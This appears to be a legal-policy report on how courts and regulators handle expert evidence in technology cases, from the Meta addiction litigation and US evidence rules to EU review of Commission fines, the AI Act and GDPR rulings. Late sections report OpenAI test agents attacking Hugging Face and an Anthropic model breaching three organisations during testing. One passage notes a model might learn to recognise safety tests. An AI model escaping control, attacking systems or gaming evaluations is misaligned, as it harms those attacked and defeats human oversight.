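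Judge Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the plaintiffs' evidence on causation. Meta argued that its executives couldn't have lied about addiction because psychiatry's standard manual doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she replied that the manual dated from 2013 and that the executives had denied in general terms that the products were addictive. She quoted the line "addiction is common on IG" from an internal Meta document, so the states' experts had support from the company's own staff.

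Judges also exclude testimony from companies' experts. In March 2026 she barred three opinions from two defence experts. *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that this kept the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children. In July, Judge Kuhl barred part of a late report for Snap because the plaintiff had no fair chance to respond, according to Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial*. That month Law360 reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had refused to exclude the states' damages expert, days after calling the states' proposed $1.4 trillion penalty "unreasonable."

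Hollingsworth's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), written by defence lawyers with an interest in strict gatekeeping, argues that the federal court left to the jury questions that the 2023 amendment had assigned to the judge. The outcome did differ from the painkiller case. In both cases the experts applied the Bradford Hill criteria to a group of related conditions, but only the social media experts survived the challenge to their testimony. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the states' settlement with Meta on August 26, the day the parties announced it, so no appeals court will decide whether the states' experts should have been admitted at trial.

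### Who is available

Meta once estimated, in a passage the plaintiffs quoted to Judge Kuhl, that "fewer than 10 people in the world" had Béjar's qualifications, and that most of them were retired or worked for its competitors. People who have worked on the safety of the most advanced AI models are probably scarce too. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

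Employees of a rival lab know the technology, but they would gain if the defendant lost, and their employer might fear the same questions in its own trial. Former employees of the defendant may still own its shares or have signed confidentiality agreements. OpenAI used to require departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after Vox reported it.

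A subpoena can make former employees describe what they saw despite such agreements, but a federal judge can excuse them from giving expert opinions that nobody has hired them to give. If a state hires them, the company may ask the judge to disqualify them because they know its secrets. Béjar avoided much of this trouble because his evidence was mostly about events he had witnessed.

Academics are more independent, with some exceptions. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that over half of the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A past grant rarely disqualifies an expert, because judges generally leave bias to cross-examination. Jurors may still care, especially if the expert depends on the developer for early access to its next model.

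Expert fees are modest by the standards of this litigation. Hancock reportedly charged Minnesota $600 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours of testing would cost $300,000. Protective orders can also limit an expert's later work, which may be a bigger deterrent.

Outside evaluators are an obvious source of witnesses. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work autonomously, says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credit. Evaluators like this have published methods and have run the same tests on several companies' models, which an expert needs in order to say that one model is unusually bad. But they see unreleased models only with the developer's permission. An evaluator that testified against OpenAI might not be invited to test its next model, and other labs might become less willing to give it access.

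Developers have some control even over tests of their public products. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safeguards, so it could close an expert's account in the middle of an experiment. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on developers to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith. A state with a lawsuit under way can instead ask the judge to order access.

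Government testers don't need to please a developer in the same way, but states can't freely use them as expert witnesses. The main federal testing group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Under *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951), federal agencies can stop their employees from testifying in cases that don't involve the federal government, so California would need the department's permission.

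An outsider without any of this access could still test the products the public uses. That may be enough for the claims about ChatGPT and children, but it won't be for California's claim about OpenAI's internal experiments.

### Evidence from a machine

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on an AI tool, but it doesn't clearly cover a tool's output if nobody testifies as an expert. The Advisory Committee gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The committee therefore proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as expert testimony.

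It published the proposal for comment in August 2025, over the Justice Department's dissent, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 it rewrote the rule so that the side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. It then decided not to republish the new version until it had consulted technology experts at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

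Rule 707 wouldn't apply to a chatbot's dangerous reply, which a state offers to show what the chatbot wrote rather than as an opinion. It could apply to software that labels replies as dangerous. If OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged 5,000 conversations as encouraging self-harm, a state that wanted to use that count without an expert would have to prove that the system was reliable, using information that OpenAI holds. The committee's draft notes would also have judges ask whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system and whether the opponent could get access to it. A state could raise the same questions when a company offers its own automated safety tests as evidence, and judges can already ask them under Rule 702 when an expert relies on the tests.

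### Hearing both experts together

Australian judges often hear opposing experts at the same time, which lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree, where they disagree and why. In court they sit together, and the judge takes them through the disputed points one by one. They can comment on each other's answers and question each other, and the lawyers can still cross-examine them. The Trivago experts did this, which is partly why the judge had so little left to decide.

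The evidence for having experts testify together is favourable but weak. An Australian tribunal that reviewed its own use of the method in 2005 found that its members mostly liked it. Hazel Genn, who evaluated a small pilot in Manchester, reported in 2012 that judges thought the method saved time and made disagreements clearer. Both studies rely largely on the opinions of people who had chosen to use it, and neither assigned cases at random, so they can't show that judges decided cases more accurately. The law professor Gary Edmond has criticised Australian courts for assuming that experts who sit together will behave like disinterested scientists.

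The joint report may be the most valuable part of the method for a government with an AI case. It would force the company's expert to say before trial which prompts, model version and grading rules would be fair, and the two experts might then run one test together. The company's expert, who may know the model far better, could also comment directly on the state expert's evidence. American judges have occasionally used the method, mostly in trials without a jury. It doesn't help a state whose expert is wrong, and when two good experts still disagree, the judge may want to hear from a neutral one.

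## Experts and advisers appointed by the court

American judges can go beyond the experts that the two sides hire. They can appoint their own expert witness, take private advice from a specialist, delegate part of the work or ask for a lesson in the technology. These options differ mainly in whether the parties can test what the judge hears.

| Device | Who chooses the person | Can the parties question them? | Is what they say evidence? |
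|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, sometimes from the parties' suggestions | Yes, before and during trial | Yes |
| Technical adviser | The judge | Usually not | No |
| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | They argue before the master and can object to the findings | No, but the judge can adopt the findings |
| Tutorial | Usually each side picks its own teacher | The judge asks most of the questions | Usually not |
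| Advisory jury | The judge and lawyers, from the ordinary jury pool | No | No, the verdict is only advice |

### Experts who testify

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert witness, with or without suggestions from the parties. The expert must agree to serve, report the findings to both sides, and answer questions under oath before trial and in court. The parties can still call their own experts.

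In the software copyright case *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1991), Judge George Pratt appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, to help him decide how much of Computer Associates' program Altai had copied. Computer Associates argued on appeal that Pratt had relied too heavily on Davis, but the appeals court found that Pratt had reached his own decision.

The best-known panel of court experts worked on the silicone breast implant litigation, in which thousands of women blamed implants for diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing the federal cases, appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. They reviewed the published research for two years and reported that it didn't show that implants caused these diseases. The Institute of Medicine reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

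Judge Pointer's panel could work from published studies, but in an AI case the company will hold much of the data. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) describes a more similar case. The plaintiffs said that a planned school for disabled children stood on an earthquake fault, and the defendants had refused to allow tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't met their burden of proof, but he didn't want to decide a matter of children's safety that way. He reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The judge ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger.

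A judge could similarly appoint someone to use OpenAI's machines to test the experimental models that California says attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI would find it harder to object to a neutral tester than to the state's expert.

A court-appointed expert's work can also go unused. In *Oracle v. Google*, a copyright dispute over Android, Oracle's expert put the damages as high as $6.1 billion. Judge William Alsup appointed his own economist, James Kearl, who prepared a separate estimate. Neither jury needed it. After the first trial, in 2012, the judge ruled that copyright didn't protect the disputed material. In 2016 a second jury found that Google's use was fair.

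### Advisers who don't testify

A technical adviser helps the judge understand the subject but doesn't give evidence. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby's injuries at birth, the trial judge consulted an economist about how to calculate the damages. The appeals court held that judges have an inherent power to consult such advisers outside Rule 706, and described the adviser as a "sounding board." Because the economist wasn't a source of evidence, the government had no right to cross-examine him. The court expected such appointments to be very rare, and recommended that trial judges write a job description for the adviser and get an affidavit afterwards confirming that the adviser had kept to it.

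*TechSearch v. Intel* (2002) was a patent suit over microprocessors. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, allowed an adviser but said judges should add safeguards by choosing advisers through a fair and open procedure, keeping them from bringing in outside evidence, and putting on the record what they taught. Some courts that hear many patent cases now appoint advisers fairly routinely.

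Advising a judge can come close to deciding a question for them. In 1996 Judge Robert Jones in Oregon consulted four scientists about breast implants without waiting for Judge Pointer's panel. They attended a hearing on the plaintiffs' experts and reported to him, and he then excluded the testimony that implants caused disease. A 2001 report for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, describes both panels. An adviser on AI who explains how a language model picks its next word is teaching the judge, but if the adviser says the state's figure for the model's failure rate is too high, the state ought to be able to cross-examine them.

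### Lessig and the limits on special masters

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson tried to delegate much more in a dispute that preceded the main Microsoft trial. The government said Microsoft had broken a 1995 consent judgment by bundling Internet Explorer with Windows 95. In December 1997 the judge appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who specialised in the internet, as special master. Lessig was to hear evidence and propose findings of fact and law by the end of May 1998. Microsoft accused him of bias, citing an e-mail in which he joked about selling his soul by installing Internet Explorer.

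The appeals court ended the appointment in June 1998 without relying on the e-mail. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs special masters, allowed a judge to delegate questions like these only in exceptional conditions. Judge Jackson had cited the complicated technology and the need for speed. The appeals judges held that neither was enough, because Lessig would in effect have decided the central question in the case, which Microsoft had a right to have a judge decide. They contrasted this role with tasks such as calculating damages.

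Judge Jackson heard the main antitrust case against Microsoft himself. He later invited Lessig to file a brief, which Microsoft could read and answer.

Rule 53 has changed since then, but it still wouldn't let a federal judge routinely refer the question of whether ChatGPT is dangerous to a master. A master can do much more if the parties agree. Without their agreement, a master can still manage discovery that the judge has no time for, such as a dispute over which of several thousand safety reviews are privileged. The judge must reconsider any findings that a party challenges, unless the parties have agreed to a more limited review.

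### Tutorials and advisory juries

A tutorial is the cheapest way to educate a judge. In 2018, when San Francisco and Oakland were suing five oil companies over rising seas, Judge Alsup asked both sides to teach him climate science and sent them questions in advance. Chevron's lawyer accepted the main conclusions of the UN's climate panel, and the judge gave the other four companies two weeks to say whether they disagreed with the lawyer. Judge Alsup accepted the science but dismissed the case that June on legal grounds.

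A judge could do the same with an AI company, asking OpenAI to explain, in front of the state's expert, how it isolates its test agents. But these presentations usually aren't sworn evidence, and the company's engineer may explain the technology more clearly than the state's expert. The judge may hear from the company that a model "refuses" dangerous requests and not think to ask how often it does.

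An advisory jury gives a judge the opinion of ordinary people when the parties have no right to a binding jury verdict. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers planned to use one in the states' 2026 trial of Meta, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL*. The eight jurors were to consider whether Meta's statements had been deceptive, while she alone would decide whether the company had broken a federal children's privacy law, according to MLex. Four of the 29 states went first, according to Tech Policy Press' *Four states take Meta to trial in California*. The case settled before the jurors could advise her.

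The same judge had used an advisory jury that May, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," the judge said, according to Michigan Public, and that promise made the jury's advice close to a verdict. She also said that substantial evidence supported the finding, which could make an appeal difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

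Advisory jurors know no more about the technology than the judge does. They are well placed to say whether Meta's statements would mislead a parent, but not whether 490 trials of a chatbot are enough.

### Why judges rarely appoint experts

The best count of Rule 706 appointments is old, from a survey that Cecil and Willging began in 1988. They sent questionnaires to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 of those, or 20 per cent, had ever appointed an expert, and just over half of the 86 had done so only once. Cecil and Willging estimated about 225 appointments in all. Most involved doctors in injury cases, engineers in patent and trade secret cases, or accountants in commercial disputes.

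Of the judges who answered the question, 87 per cent thought that a court-appointed expert would be helpful in at least some cases. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and 50 said that few cases needed such help. Thirty-nine cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties choose the evidence. One of them said, "If a lawyer fails to explain the basis for a case, that's his problem." Fourteen mentioned the difficulty of finding a neutral expert, and 14 the difficulty of paying one. Thirteen said judges often notice the need too late, and 11 thought that many judges didn't know the procedure.

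Later writers describe the same reluctance but don't give a comparable count. Sidak (2013), who had served as a court's damages expert, calls the practice "rarely employed" in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*. vLex's *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* reports growing use in bankruptcy cases.

The parties seldom ask the court to appoint an expert. In the interviews, 54 of 61 judges said the appointment had been their own idea. One of these judges, a former trial lawyer, thought parties were wrong not to ask and called a request for a neutral expert "a powerful tool", because it shows confidence that any neutral expert would agree with them. A state with a sound measurement might do well to ask, since the company wins if the expert evidence is evenly balanced. But the request would be very risky, since a neutral expert who disagreed with the state's measurement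 could end the case.

### What the Reference Manual tells judges about AI

Most judges will get their first neutral account of AI from the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), which the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published on December 31, 2025. The manual has new guides to computer science and AI, and the Center distributes printed copies to federal judges.

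Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, tell judges that they need to know which questions to ask but don't need to be coders. Is the model being used for its intended purpose? Does the judge or jury understand its limits? Is its output relevant and reliable enough to admit? If an algorithm helped make a judicial decision, is there a record that an appeals court can review?

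Much of their advice would help a state. They think a single ruling can't establish that "AI" is reliable, the way courts now accept DNA analysis, because each system has its own data, design and purpose. They want judges to look at how a system performed at the moment in dispute as well as in its developer's tests. They doubt that outside scientists can properly review a system without its algorithm, weights and data. They are also sceptical of companies that withhold these as trade secrets, because judges can issue protective orders.

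One of their examples would be useful in cross-examination. Researchers at Stanford built a program that diagnosed tuberculosis from chest X-rays and seemed to do better than doctors. Other scientists found that it was also using the edge of the image, which showed whether the X-ray came from a portable machine. Hospitals use those machines for sicker patients, so the program raised its score for a reason unrelated to the lungs. A chatbot company's safety scores could be misleading for similar reasons, for instance if the model has learned to recognise the test.

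The guide has gaps for a case like California's. Baker and Hobart mostly discuss AI output as evidence, such as a facial recognition match, and say little about a government suing a developer over its product. They don't explain how to estimate a rare failure rate or check an automated grader. They also stress that many AI systems learn as people use them, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer changes them. A judge who didn't know this might believe OpenAI if it said that the model from July could no longer exist, even though the company could have kept a copy.

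A neutral manual can also become a political target. In February 2026 the Center withdrew a chapter on climate science after Republican attorneys general complained that it was biased.

### Courts with built-in expertise

German civil judges routinely appoint the expert, usually from lists of specialists vetted by professional chambers. The expert writes a report, and the parties can comment on it, challenge the expert for bias and ask questions at a hearing. Each party can also hire its own expert, but judges generally treat that expert's report as part of the party's argument. The American legal historian John Langbein praised this system in 1985 for avoiding partisan experts. Its weakness is that so much depends on one person. If a German court appointed a poor evaluator to test a chatbot, the losing party would have to persuade the judge to doubt an expert the judge had chosen.

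The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and serves 18 EU countries, has engineers and scientists as judges. Panels in its central division normally have two legal judges and one technical judge, and its appeals panels have three legal judges and two technical judges. Local divisions can add a technical judge when a party asks for one. Technical judges vote, so they have to persuade their colleagues rather than advise them. Many work part time and have other jobs in patent law, so the court has to keep them off cases that involve their clients.

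English judges can sit with an assessor, a specialist who advises the judge but doesn't vote. In ship collision cases, the assessors have long been experienced mariners. The Court of Appeal held in *The Bow Spring* (2004) that a judge should tell the parties what the assessors advised so that their lawyers can respond. The UK also has specialist tribunals. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a lawyer usually chairs a panel with two other members, who are often economists or have business experience.

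These courts suit fields with a steady supply of similar cases. There are still few AI enforcement suits, and they are scattered among the courts of different states. An "AI judge" appointed today might also know little about the models at issue in 2030. A standing list of assessors would be easier to keep current. In the United States, juries limit all of these options, since an expert on the bench can't decide facts that belong to a jury.

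### Objections and safeguards

Lawyers worry most that the expert will influence the judge in private. More than half of the judges who answered Cecil and Willging's question had talked to their expert without the parties present, though about half kept to practical matters such as availability. One expert, with the parties' agreement, sat beside the judge through a long trial and discussed the evidence during breaks, and neither told the parties what they had said. Other judges recorded the conversations and disclosed them, which is much safer and adds little burden. The English rule on assessors works the same way.

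A neutral expert may also be wrong, or may belong to one camp in a divided field. Judges told Cecil and Willging that the outcome was consistent with the court expert's advice in 51 of 58 cases. This doesn't prove that the expert decided the case, since many of the judges said that other evidence mattered too, but it does show that a party has little chance of winning once the expert's advice goes against it. The drafters of Rule 706 feared that these experts would acquire "an aura of infallibility", as quoted in Carolina Academic Press' *§ 24.07 Court-Appointed Experts*.

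Judges can reduce the problem by not telling the jury who appointed the expert, but the jury found out in six of the seven jury trials that Cecil and Willging examined on this point. Tennessee's *Rule 706* generally bars judges from choosing experts on questions for a jury. A state suing in its own courts should check the local rule before asking for a court-appointed expert.

It helps to appoint several specialists and ask them to report where their field disagrees. But even a careful panel answers only the questions the judge asks. Judge Pointer's scientists studied immune and connective-tissue diseases. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration reported a possible link between implants and a rare cancer, which the scientists had not been asked to study.

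Finding a neutral AI expert will be hard because so many specialists work for developers or receive funding from them. Only six of 66 judges in the 1993 study reported trouble finding someone, but 29 had used personal or professional contacts, and a few had appointed friends. Even a formal search may not prevent conflicts of interest. After Judge Pointer's panel reported, the plaintiffs' lawyers objected that one member had financial dealings with implant manufacturers while he was serving, but the judge kept the report. Oracle tried to have Kearl removed because he had also worked as an expert for Samsung, which sells Android phones, but Judge Alsup refused.

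A judge choosing an expert can get nominations from a scientific society, ask candidates to disclose their funding and clients, and let each side strike names. The judge could also choose someone from outside the AI field. Many disputes over a chatbot's failure rate concern sampling, graders and margins of error, and a good statistician with no ties to any AI company could help with these.

In most civil cases the parties pay the court's expert in whatever shares the judge orders, and the judge can later charge the cost to the loser. If a small state sued OpenAI, the judge could order OpenAI to advance most of the money, though the state might have to repay it if it lost. The expense is harder to justify to a state legislature if the expert's report helps the other side.

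## When a regulator decides first and a court reviews

In much of Europe, a court sees a technical case only after a regulator has ruled against the company and set a fine.

Suppose a regulator finds that a chatbot gives dangerous replies to 1 in 1,000 questions about dieting, and the company's expert says 1 in 5,000. In an ordinary lawsuit, the judge has to choose between the experts, and the government loses if the judge can't. A court reviewing a regulator's decision instead asks whether the regulator got its figure from sound evidence by a defensible method. So the company's expert has to find a flaw in the regulator's work, and offering a different number may not be enough.

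In return, the regulator has to do more work before it decides. It must explain its reasoning in writing, show the company the evidence and deal with the company's objections. If it leaves a gap, its lawyers usually can't fill it later in court.

This assumes that the law requires judges to defer to the regulator to some degree. In the General Motors brake case, the judge did not have to defer to the car-safety regulator's view of the brakes, and GM won.

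### How closely EU courts look

Companies challenge decisions of the European Commission, the EU's executive, in the General Court in Luxembourg. The loser there can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

In 2007 the General Court upheld the European Commission's €497 million fine on Microsoft for withholding information that rivals needed to make their servers work with Windows. The judges said they would give complex technical assessments only limited review. They would check that the Commission had followed procedure, given reasons, got its facts right and made no "manifest error", but they wouldn't replace its assessment with their own.

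Courts can examine a regulator's decision closely even when their review is limited. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a merger between packaging companies that the Commission lost, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusions.

In an older case, the Technical University of Munich wanted an exemption from customs duty for an electron microscope it had imported from Japan. The Commission refused after a group of experts advised that a European microscope would do as well. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the refusal invalid, partly because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the chemistry, biology and geography the university wanted the microscope for. An AI regulator could lose for the same reason if it relies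 on a panel of distinguished people with no experience of testing models.

The courts let regulators act before the science is settled. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to human health. The judges said that a regulator needn't wait for proof that a danger is real and serious, but can't act on a purely hypothetical risk. Much of the argument about catastrophic AI risk would be about whether a particular danger is more than hypothetical.

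EU courts review fines more closely. They have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. The European Commission's *Article 101* page shows the same rule in the EU's AI Act. The Commission also has to prove the violation, and the courts give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt. The company therefore has a better chance than the phrase "limited review" suggests.

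### Five large fines

The Commission's antitrust fines on technology companies are the best available record of how this works in practice.

| Case | Commission's fine | Result in court | What the judges faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | €2.42 billion, 2017 | Upheld in 2021, final in 2024 | One secondary finding |
| Google Android | €4.34 billion, 2018 | Cut to €4.125 billion in 2022, final in July 2026 | Analysis of one set of contracts, and a missing hearing |
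| Intel | €1.06 billion, 2009 | Annulled in 2022, final in 2024 | Calculations about rebates |
| Qualcomm | €997 million, 2018 | Annulled in 2022 | Poor records, a late change to the case, and facts ignored |
| Google AdSense | €1.49 billion, 2019 | Annulled by the General Court in 2024 | Assumptions about how long contracts lasted |

In the Shopping case, the Commission said that Google put its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results while its algorithms pushed rival services down. It analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. By the last appeal, the parties were mostly arguing about whether favouring your own service can break antitrust law at all.

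In the Android case, the Commission objected to contracts that required phone makers to install Google's search and browser apps, discouraged them from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android, or paid them a share of revenue for not installing rival search apps. The General Court threw out the finding on revenue sharing. It found errors in the Commission's analysis of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched the payments, and said the Commission should have given Google an oral hearing on that analysis. The court then set its own fine, only about 5 per cent lower than the Commission's, "to better reflect the gravity and duration of the infringement," as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *European court fines Google over €4bn* (2022).

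Google lost its final appeal on July 2, 2026. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Court was entitled to find that people tend to stick with apps already on their phones, and that Google hadn't shown that the quality of its services alone explained their choices. It also held that the Commission didn't always have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. This is close to the lenient causation test that the American appeals court used in the Microsoft case.

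The court annulled Intel's fine because of flaws in the Commission's calculations. Intel had given computer makers rebates for buying nearly all their processors from it, and the Commission calculated whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them. Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips, has to buy at least 80 from Intel, and would lose a €1,000 rebate if it bought the other 20 elsewhere. A rival would have to cut its price by €50 a chip to make up for the rebate. If the maker could switch only 10 chips, the rival would have to cut its price by €100 a chip. The required price cut therefore depends on how many chips the maker could switch, and Intel persuaded the judges that the Commission's estimate for Dell was open to doubt. The judges found other errors for other customers, such as treating results from a short period as true of a much longer one.

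The Commission decided the Intel case in May 2009 and lost the final appeal in October 2024. It did reimpose a smaller fine for a part of the conduct that the judges hadn't questioned, and in December 2025 the General Court cut that fine to about €237 million.

Qualcomm had paid Apple to use only Qualcomm's 4G modem chips. The General Court held that the Commission hadn't kept proper records of its meetings and calls with other companies, including some of Qualcomm's rivals. The Commission had also accused Qualcomm over two types of chip, then dropped one from its decision without letting the company redo its economic analysis. It had also ignored that, for most of the period, Apple had no technical alternative to Qualcomm's chips for the iPhone. This was the only annulment in which the judges faulted the Commission for overlooking a technical fact.

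The AdSense case concerned contracts that stopped websites from showing search ads from Google's rivals. The judges accepted most of the Commission's findings, but said it had assumed the restrictions lasted for the full length of each contract, including extensions, without considering whether rivals could have competed when a contract came up for renewal.

These annulments should worry AI regulators. The judges faulted the Commission for keeping poor notes, extending a figure beyond what its data supported, or refusing a hearing that would have taken about a day, not for misreading code. A regulator measuring a chatbot's failure rate could easily make the second mistake, for instance by testing a model in one month and fining its developer for a year.

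### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's AI Act uses this method for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

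About 40 of the 140 staff at the Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. The office usually starts with a request for information. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can require a developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines apply to breaches of the rules on risk, but also to giving incomplete or misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which are much easier to prove.

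The European Commission can get access to a model on better terms than an American state can. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to the level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be and make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do, so that the company can't learn the government's case from the logs.

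The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to an expert it thinks is biased. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 experts in subjects such as frontier AI and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel* page).

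In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it has opened a formal case. There must be a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. Florida has asked a judge for a comparable order against OpenAI.

Before it fines a developer, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file, including other companies' secrets, but its employees see a redacted version. The regulation doesn't mention an oral hearing. After the Android and Qualcomm rulings, a fined company would very likely complain that 50 pages weren't enough to answer disputed model evaluations, and that the Commission should have heard its engineers.

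The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Whether the Act covers a laboratory accident

The Commission's first test came quickly, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

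Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence in the Act's exemptions for research. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." Another article excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought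 it was a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

An unnamed Commission official, however, told Euronews that the Commission won't police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a reason to regulate the tests, but it doesn't show that the Act does so.

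The Commission can make better arguments from the text. One is that the exemption for testing doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions," and the agents attacked a real company. But the Act defines that phrase as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 may help it more. Under them, a model's life starts with its main training run, so a developer that goes on to sell the model could have had duties while still testing it. This argument works only if the models that escaped are earlier stages of a model the company has since released.

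OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't punish it for something it did before the Commission's power to fine model developers began on August 2. The attack happened before then. The Commission might answer that the failure to assess the risk continued after August 2.

EU judges interpret statutes themselves and give the Commission no latitude on what they mean. So the AI Office might examine the agents' logs thoroughly, reach a careful finding about OpenAI's security, and still lose because the court interprets "research" differently.

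### Two fines that stopped at jurisdiction

Privacy regulators were the first to act against AI companies, using the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law. Two of their cases show how well a company can defend itself without discussing its technology.

Italy's regulator, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT after press reports of a bug on March 20, 2023 that exposed some users' data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company hadn't reported the leak to the Garante, hadn't identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, hadn't told people enough about that training, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet.

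OpenAI challenged the fine on ten grounds, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) decided the case on the first alone. Under the GDPR, a company with its main EU office in one country generally answers to that country's regulator for cross-border matters. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak. The Garante opened its formal case three weeks before Ireland's regulator formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU base on February 15, 2024. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the Garante was entitled to open the case but should have passed it to Ireland after the recognition.

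The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, and had sent its files on the continuing ones to Ireland. Judge Colla found no legal basis for the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion from the EU's data-protection board, which says that a pending case moves with the company until a regulator makes a final decision. The court had suspended the fine a year earlier, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

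So no judge has ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on Italians' data. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports on an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. The worry is that a company under investigation can apparently change its regulator by opening an office. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission enforces their rules across the EU.

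The British case is about Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a facial-recognition search to customers such as police forces. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' data. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, cancelled the fine in October 2023. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* reports that the tribunal held the law didn't apply to Clearview's work because the company served only foreign governments.

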